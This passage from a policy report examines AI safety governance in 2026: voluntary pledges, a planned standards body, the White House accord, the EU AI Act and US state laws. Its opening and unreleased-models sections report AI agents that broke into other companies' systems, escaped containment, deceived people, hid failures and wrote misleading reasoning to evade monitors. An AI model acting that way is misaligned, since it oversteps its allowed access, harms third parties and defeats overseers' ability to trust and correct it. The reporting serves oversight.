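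CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* shows that Meta issued its statement on the same day as a press report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reports that the company promised to publish a full account once it had all the facts.

Google had known about the incidents for about seven weeks. It told the Guardian, whose report The Irish Times carried, that public disclosure was unnecessary because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped in all three cases. Google also made sure the three companies knew. This defence is reasonable as regards the victims, but other developers could have learned from the incidents. Disclosing cases in which a model stopped when it should would also have given outsiders a more complete picture of how often models stop and how often they carry on.

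The four companies in the table also have the four highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. These companies have highly capable models, run many tests, and attract reporters and employees who are willing to talk. All of this makes an incident more likely to happen or to become public, so the overlap does not show that good grades cause break-ins.

Suppose one company has ten break-ins, notices eight and publishes all eight. Another has 40, notices four and publishes two. The second company has four times as many break-ins but publishes a quarter as many. Any ranking based on reported incidents would put it ahead because it noticed and published fewer.

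The reported incidents involving Chinese models are less serious. The Straits Times cites a Reuters review from September that identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions. There was no evidence that any had escaped its operator's control. The developers may contain their agents well, or the models may not yet be good enough to get out, which would fit GLM-5.3's three completed scenarios out of 13. It is also possible that agents escaped and nobody noticed or reported it. This is hard to dismiss because two of Anthropic's victims noticed nothing, but their experience is not evidence that Chinese models escaped.

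Independent investigators can fill some of these gaps if a company lets them in. OpenAI invited three, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and gave them far more access than outsiders usually get. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says otherwise.

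The investigation was still narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. By OpenAI's own timeline, agents left their first message on 12 May and were still breaking into the company's internal systems on 19 July. The investigators studied one week out of nearly ten, and the weeks they did not study include most of the warning signs that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on.

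METR has since called for deeper investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether training had reinforced the bad behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without those facts, it is hard to compare incidents at different companies.

### Models that nobody outside can use

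The Hugging Face attack came mainly from a model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so withholding the model from the public would not have prevented the attack.

By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about whether certain models should ever be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with these debates. They said unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

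According to this account, the problem arises partly because training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and a more capable model finds more ways to succeed by cheating. Researchers have relied on reading the model's written reasoning to catch such cheating. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people checking it. If so, the monitoring software that OpenAI says would have caught the July incident may work less well on the next generation of models.

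Anonymous accounts like these deserve some caution. The people most worried about a model are probably the most willing to talk to a reporter, and outsiders cannot examine the models. But the complaints fit what the companies have published about the summer's incidents, and neither company dismissed them. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

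One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built on them, such as tools for science or business. This would keep the weights away from the public and deny criminals direct use of the model, but it would do much less to prevent accidents. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Business Today reports that researchers gave a similar warning about internal testing and use. A company might also give its own staff and agents freer use of a model than it would allow customers.

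Outsiders would know even less about such models than they do now. Independent testers can study a public model, and users quickly find its faults. With an internal model, they depend on what the company chooses to publish, what its employees leak and what its victims notice. According to Gioino, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan thought running them without cyber safeguards might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, though he did not say which.

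Running a dangerous workplace also takes different skills from judging a finished product. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in protest at the industry's lack of care. In an essay that thezvi quotes, he wrote that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

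## Voluntary norms and shared standards

Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants, but developers' efforts to agree on shared practices have so far been almost entirely voluntary. They have signed pledges, exchanged warnings in private and planned a body to write standards for the industry. These measures can help a group that wants to be careful but lacks the knowledge or the money. Few of them penalize carelessness, which they would have to do to influence a group that doesn't want to be careful.

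### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

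The signatories were unusually varied. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, as well as Mistral from France, the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi and Z.ai from China. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign, and neither did any university or open collective.

The deadline seems to have had some effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks within about ten days of the Paris summit, and Bengio and colleagues found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025. But six of the original sixteen, including Z.ai, had still not published one when SaferAI did its audit that year.

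The six faced no consequences, as the commitments provided for no inspector and no penalty. Each company also chose its own thresholds. Cohere published a framework as promised, but it ranked last in SaferAI's audit. The promise not to deploy has also weakened, since Anthropic stopped promising a unilateral pause in February 2026, which is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul.

### Warnings between rivals

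Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to tell one another about threats, worrying new capabilities, and flaws in their safeguards. If one company reports a trick that gets past its filters, the others can check their own models before an attacker tries it.

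None of those six companies is Chinese, and xAI and Mistral aren't among them either, so the developers with the weakest safeguards don't get the warnings. But sending the warnings to everyone would carry a risk, because people could learn how to use a working trick from its description.

Outsiders cannot count the attacks that a confidential exchange prevents, but the events of summer 2026 were not encouraging. Anthropic looked for its own break-ins only after a public announcement by OpenAI prompted it to, and members of a private exchange can share only what they have noticed.

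### Reporting tests in a common form

A developer can publish test results without giving readers enough information to judge them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a 28-item checklist of what developers should disclose about their tests for chemical and biological dangers. It includes how the developer graded the answers, how hard it tried to get the model's best performance, how human experts did on the same questions, and what result would have changed its conclusion. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer leaves it out of the public report and shows it to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it has seen the detail.

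Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving a sample question and stating what evidence would have overturned the developer's conclusion. Individually, the reports did much worse. For any single test, the Gemini report fully or partly met at most five of the 19 applicable criteria.

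The missing details can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which looks like no progress. OpenAI used a version in which the model had to pick one correct answer. When SecureBio ran its recommended version, in which the model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues compared its scores with those of human experts and found that it beat them on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the rest, although the experts took a harder version of one test.

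All three reports came out before STREAM, so the study cannot show whether the checklist changes anyone's behaviour. The three researchers who did the study also helped write the checklist. They chose companies that already disclosed more than most, partly because some others had published no report on their leading models, or too little to grade.

Anyone can use STREAM, which has no members. Its three-page template could save a small developer from working out what to report. It would have less influence on a developer that prefers to say nothing, and a company could score well by describing a poor test in full.

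### A common test of safeguards

STREAM leaves each developer free to choose its own tests. In June 2026 GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a common test of biological safeguards. Business Standard reported in November that much safety testing still happens inside the companies. Two companies that each call their safeguards strong may therefore have measured different things. If every model were tested on the same questions under the same rules, a customer or a government could compare them.

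SecureBio's comparison of 52 models suggests that this is practical and that a developer can improve its result within weeks, as Google did with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The results of a common test would depend heavily on its design. Anthropic argued in a November paper that a model may refuse a request at first but comply after several follow-up questions, which a single-prompt test would miss. A test that counted only refusals would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. Many tests use another AI model to grade the answers, and Anthropic noted that these automated judges may favour models from their own developer. A common test would therefore need a judge that none of the tested companies had built, or at least several judges from different companies.

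A fair test of an open-weight model would have to include its behaviour after somebody has tried to remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that training on fewer than 100 examples has reversed some attempts to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Most current open models would probably fail such a test, and a developer that wanted to pass would have to filter its training data or withhold the weights. The test would put real pressure on the least careful developers only if failing it had consequences, and GovAI can propose a test but cannot require anyone to take it.

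### The plans of 2026

The summer's break-ins prompted a rush of new proposals. In September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on developers to slow down. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Amodei wanted outside evaluators with permanent access to each company, common safety standards among the leading developers, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the call. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued instead that companies already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace.

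Outside testers usually see a model shortly before its release. An embedded evaluator, with what Amodei called "employee-like access", could also watch training and internal use, where the summer's incidents began. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for others and that Altman had pledged to match it. The closest precedent for such permanent access is the six days that three investigators spent at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face.

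Evaluators at Anthropic cannot make Mistral or DeepSeek more careful, but, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, they could weaken the pressure to race by letting rivals see sooner whether a company has slowed down. Finding a fault does not ensure that the company fixes it, however. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers also need measurement standards, channels for reporting a failed check and a rule that companies must repair what the testers find.

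Musk proposed that developers test one another's models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic did on a small scale in 2025. His plan would include Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies," so it would cover more of the industry than the other proposals. It would also require companies to trust their rivals with unreleased models.

Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and ran it until August, suggested a US-led standards body in July. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body would set standards for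 testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). As of early December, there was no confirmed report of a launch.

The companies modeled their planned AI safety body on FINRA, which polices US stockbrokers. But US law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. The AI body would have neither, and its founders have not said how it would enforce its standards. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays reporting by The Information, the first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. They could come under the standards later if their models passed a capability threshold that the body itself would define.

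The White House accord includes companies with lower safety grades. Its signatories, who met President Trump in late September, are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The text is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), and left most of the details for later. On 3 December, administration officials and the companies set some dates, which are listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for stopping models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for these controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review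 compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check than the Seoul commitments. But the dated commitments deal mainly with models that escape their operators' control, and do not cover what a developer must do before publishing weights. The standards are also internal, so each company might write its own. Robinson told the Los Angeles Times that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". Internal teams depend on employees who feel able to speak up. In October, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and complained that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work. Their account is one side of a dispute, but it shows why an auditor chosen and paid by the company may need some protection too.

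Two broader declarations followed. In November, ten AI companies and six governments backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, but it is unclear how anyone will enforce this. On 4 December King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as attending, but not Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers. It also notes that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

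| Measure | Developers taking part | Some of those missing |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 16 at first, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot |
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Mistral, xAI, Chinese developers |
| Planned standards body | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Meta and many open-model developers, at least at first |
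| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (xAI) | Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, Chinese developers |
| Paris call | Ten, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI | Google, Meta |

### What made peer inspection work in nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the other US operators saw that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to it.

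About every two years, INPO sends a team of inspectors to each plant. Some work for INPO, and others are engineers and managers on loan from other operators. They spend around two weeks watching people work, compare what they see with INPO's standards, and grade the plant from 1 to 5. INPO shares the grades with the heads of the other companies at an annual meeting but does not publish them.

The operators face financial and regulatory pressure as well as embarrassment. They insure their plants through a mutual company that requires INPO membership and considers their INPO grades when setting premiums. Federal law also makes every operator contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance will pay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, licenses each reactor and can shut it down.

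The case of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, suggests that peer criticism had much more force once a plant could not reopen without the regulator's consent. Joseph Rees recounts in his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), that INPO's inspectors criticised the plant for years with little result. In 1987 the Commission closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a damning assessment of its management, and the company's top executives left.

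Unplanned shutdowns of US reactors became far rarer over the following two decades. INPO probably contributed to this, but the Commission was tightening its own rules at the same time.

AI has people who could act as inspectors, but it lacks most of what gave INPO's inspectors their influence. Nobody needs a licence to train a model, no regulator can close a laboratory in another country, and developers do not depend on a shared insurer. Developers also share only some of the consequences of one another's accidents. An accident at OpenAI might bring new rules for every US company, but it might also send customers to a rival. The electricity companies of 1979 mostly served separate regions, so they lost little by teaching one another, whereas AI companies compete for the same users and would worry about what a visiting engineer might learn. INPO's inspectors also knew fairly well what a well-run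 plant looked like. SaferAI's low scores for risk analysis suggest that the AI industry does not yet have a comparable understanding of good practice.

Insurance may be the easiest of these conditions to copy, since an insurer or a large customer could demand inspections without a new law. Such demands would still not reach a group that gives its model weights away and has no contract with the people who use them.

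### Do the careless stay away?

Careless companies will join voluntary measures when joining requires little of them, contrary to the usual objection that only careful groups join. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, yet it signed both the Seoul commitments and the Paris call. xAI, which also failed, signed in Seoul, and its owner is party to the White House accord. The problem is whether companies keep their commitments after joining. Mistral, for example, failed to publish the framework it had promised by the Paris summit.

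A demanding standard might therefore attract fewer of the groups it is meant to change, but it can still influence groups that don't sign it. A well-meaning developer following Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity can defer to a published standard. Companies that rent out computing power or host models could also require a test result from every customer, including those that haven't signed the standard.

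Practices sometimes spread without any agreement. Z.ai's two-week delay and tiered access for GLM-5.3 resembled, in weaker form, what US companies had done. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, a Chinese company, has set up an "Alignment & Preparedness" team to study the risks of more capable systems. This suggests that at least one developer outside most of these groups is moving in the same direction, although a new team is not itself a safeguard.

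### Competition law

Rivals that agree to sell less or delay a product normally break competition law, so Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broader exemption that would let companies coordinate a slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety.

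Lehane is probably right about talking. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement by the US competition authorities that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause concern. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has also offered to meet any laboratory with a specific worry. But the 2014 statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. That question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of contributors about it.

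Under competition law, companies face the least legal risk when they cooperate to correct honest mistakes, such as by sharing test results and warnings, and the most when they cooperate to stop a race. They may not always need an agreement to stop one, however. If each company can see what the others are doing, each may decide on its own to hold back, and US law mainly targets agreements between rivals rather than independent decisions. Evaluators might make such restraint possible by publishing what they see, though a regulator could still ask whether the companies were using the evaluators to signal to one another.

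### Who gains from common rules

The companies calling loudest for standards also stand to profit from them. Tom's Hardware points out that their open-weight rivals are close behind and cheaper to use. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warned against letting the leading companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, called the timing of the appeals for a slowdown "very suspicious". Cohere co-founder Aidan Gomez objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

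Von Thun and Loke accept that the companies' fears are at least partly genuine. The critics can have interests too. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed a draft White House plan for a public-private regulator, and such a regulator might slow down the developers who buy Nvidia's chips. Motives are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular rule would reduce harm.

A company's support for a rule is better evidence of sincerity when the rule would burden the company itself. Permanent evaluators would expose Anthropic and OpenAI to embarrassment and delay, so the companies' support for such evaluators is fairly good evidence of sincerity. Limits on China's access to advanced chips, which Amodei has also promoted and OpenAI reportedly supports, would fall mostly on competitors. These limits might be justified, but the companies' support for them is much weaker evidence of sincerity.

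A common safeguard test falls between the two. Open-weight developers would find it harder to pass, which is partly justified because users can remove their models' safeguards. The test would become a barrier to competition if it also applied to weak models that could do little damage, or if closed companies alone decided what counted as a pass. The planned standards body has this problem from the start. Developers of open models may escape its first assessments, but they would have little say in writing rules that could later bind them. Von Thun would prefer that neither industry nor rivalry between countries determine what safety means, and he points to the European Union's AI Act as a better starting point.

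## Legal minimum standards and whom they cover

Developers could break the promises they made in Seoul without penalty. A legal minimum standard binds every developer it covers, whether or not the developer agrees with it, and a regulator can usually fine those that don't comply. It doesn't apply to developers outside its scope, no matter how dangerous their models are.

Whom a law covers therefore matters at least as much as how strict it is. In the earlier example of nine careful groups and one careless group, a law that made the nine perfect would prevent far fewer wrongful releases than a law that brought the careless group up to their current standard.

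### Triggers, duties and penalties

Most of these laws define whom they cover by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

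That model would just exceed the main threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ operations as a rough sign that a model which generates text, images or video is general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt from much of the paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk.

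The Act states these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Its safety chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

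California's SB 53 has a threshold ten times as high. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every developer of such a model must publish a short report when it releases one, tell the state about critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

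New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two thresholds and impose similar duties. Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent firm, the first such requirement in the United States according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must have no financial stake in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

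| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Compute for the heaviest duties | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue for the heaviest duties | No minimum | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
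| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Research exemption | Models made and used solely for scientific research | None | Academic research at accredited New York universities | None |

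All three states require faster warning, within 24 hours, if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

A company with $10 billion in revenue could owe the EU $300 million in fines, but California could fine it only $1 million for a violation. California lawmakers cut that maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York made similar cuts. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 had fines of up to $30 million and would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains no such ban.

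The three state laws require a developer to describe its own limits and keep to them, but none now sets a level of danger above which a developer must not release a model. The EU goes further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

### China's rules and the bills in Congress

China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules focus mainly on the content a service generates, and they exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. A company like Z.ai therefore needs clearance to offer a chatbot to the public in China, but these rules require no test for dangerous capabilities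 before it publishes weights for use abroad.

Another Chinese measure from 2023 requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees if their work in the life sciences, medicine or AI touches on sensitive questions. Unlike the Western laws, it has no compute threshold, so it can apply to a small laboratory. But the value of a committee's review depends on whether its members know what to look for.

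The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The main disagreement is over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

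In November Trahan released an outline of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would leave stricter state laws in force. The full text was not yet public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under full preemption, a weak federal law could leave some developers with fewer duties than they have now. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told the panel that Keith covered that even a three-year freeze was too long, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses.

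The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). President Trump can still veto what they pass, and the scope and timing of any law are uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The administration has also tried to override state laws through an executive order and a proposed agency statement. Neither is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes.

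### Five developers under the same laws

The table below applies the rules to five hypothetical developers. It includes the New York and Illinois duties that begin in 2027 and 2028.

| Developer | EU AI Act | The three US state laws | China's rules on AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US company: 3 × 10²⁶ operations, $10 billion revenue, sells worldwide | All duties, including those for systemic risk | All duties: framework, reports, registration in New York and Illinois, audit in Illinois | None unless it serves the Chinese public |
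| Chinese company: open weights, 5 × 10²⁵ operations, used abroad | Systemic-risk duties if it places the model on the EU market; needs an EU representative | None, because it is below 10²⁶ | Assessment and registration for a public service at home; nothing for the downloads abroad |
| Mid-sized European company: 3 × 10²⁵ operations, €200 million revenue | All duties, including those for systemic risk | None, because it is below 10²⁶ | None unless it serves the Chinese public |
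| US university: small protein-design model | Probably none, because the model is not general-purpose | None, because it is too small and too specialised | None |
| Open collective: briefly fine-tunes another developer's 3 × 10²⁵ model | None of the duties on model developers | None | None unless it serves the Chinese public |

The US laws cover only one of the five. If the Chinese company used more than 10²⁶ operations next time, it would have to provide the basic reports for any model it made available in those states and, with enough revenue, the rest as well. Collecting a fine would be much harder if the company had no office or assets in the United States. EU regulators have the same difficulty. They can write to the company's representative and order a model off the European market, but they cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded.

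The collective escapes these duties because of how the laws treat modification. The Commission's guidelines make a modifier responsible as a developer only if it uses more than about a third of the original model's training compute, which here would be 10²⁵ operations. California counts fine-tuning toward a model's total compute, but it defines a developer by the compute that developer itself used. These rules exempt thousands of harmless projects. But removing a model's trained refusals takes very little compute, so the change most relevant to safety is among the least likely to trigger a legal duty.

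New York's exemption for universities has little effect now, because no academic group comes near 10²⁶ operations. It could matter for a large public computing project, and the law also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to New York's universities. Less obviously, the law may not cover an institute that belongs to a foreign government, because its definition of a "person" includes any "nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". That wording does cover a volunteer collective.

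### What floors achieve

The clearest benefit is that a company can no longer drop a promise quietly. When xAI weakened its safety policy in 2025, it gave no clear reason. Since January 2026, a large developer covered by SB 53 must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework. xAI could still weaken its policy, but it would have to justify the change publicly. Covered developers must also report their risk assessments by the time they release a model.

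The duty to follow one's own framework leaves a company that makes precise promises more exposed to fines than one that promises only to "consider" a safeguard. California requires each framework to describe thresholds and protections, but it does not require the thresholds to be low or the protections to work. The law also allows a clause that makes a company's commitments depend on what its competitors do, provided that the company publishes it.

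Smaller frontier developers have duties but face no civil fine for neglecting them. The penalty sections of SB 53, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, and New York's equivalent law apply only to large developers.

SB 53's incident rules are narrow. Under AGORA's text of the law, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-ins of summer 2026 caused no such harm. They might have qualified under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers to get round controls, but only if the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Most of them could probably have gone unreported. The state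 keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from 2027.

Mistral is a useful test of whether a legal minimum standard makes a company more careful. It is based in the EU and signed the Code of Practice, yet the Future of Life Institute ranked it last. This is partly because the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, two months before the Commission could impose fines, and because models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

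The index's criteria also differ from the law's requirements. Under the Code, a developer sends its full safety documents to the EU's AI Office and publishes summaries only where the risks require it, whereas the institute's reviewers relied mostly on public evidence. Mistral did not answer their questionnaire. It may have done work that the reviewers never saw, or it may have done little and expected no penalty. We can't tell which from the grade, but being in the EU clearly did not lead Mistral to publish the record that California now requires of its largest developers.

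### When a weak rule lowers safety

A legal minimum standard can also make a product less safe than it would be with no rule. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari show this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), using a model of two kinds of company. A *generalist* builds a general-purpose AI model and chooses how much to invest in its safety. A *specialist* then adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine, and can make it safer. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

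In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally and no rule applies, each adds 0.25. The product's safety reaches 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs, or 0.1875.

Suppose a regulator now requires the specialist, and only the specialist, to reach 0.40. The generalist can add nothing, because the specialist must make up the difference to sell the product at all. The formulas of Laufer and colleagues then give these results:

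| Rule | Generalist adds | Final safety | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rule backfires if it applies only to the specialist and sets a floor that is below the safety level the two companies would have reached anyway, but high enough for the generalist to profit by cutting its own effort. In this example, those floors lie between 0.375 and 0.50. A lower floor changes nothing, because the generalist earns more by continuing to invest. Laufer and colleagues prove that this version of the model always has such a range, however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets some.

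Their remedy is a suitable minimum standard for both companies. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without a rule. Each would have been willing to invest more if it could have trusted the other to do the same, and the law gives them that assurance. A strict standard for the specialist alone achieves the same level of safety in this example, but leaves the specialist with no profit and therefore no reason to stay in business.

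The model applies directly to proposals to regulate only the uses of AI and not the developers of base models. The US state laws do the reverse, and in this example a minimum standard for the generalist alone raises the final product's safety. A requirement of 0.40 raises it to 0.65. Laufer and colleagues warn that regulating only the generalist can still fall short of the best result, since a specialist may put the base model to a risky use.

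The model fits the caution gap less well in other respects. It assumes that customers pay more for safety and that the specialist obeys the law, but somebody who downloads open weights to plan an attack does neither. The proof also excludes cases where one company gets all the revenue, so it does not cover a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing from the people who adapt them.

### Small dangerous models and the price of catching them

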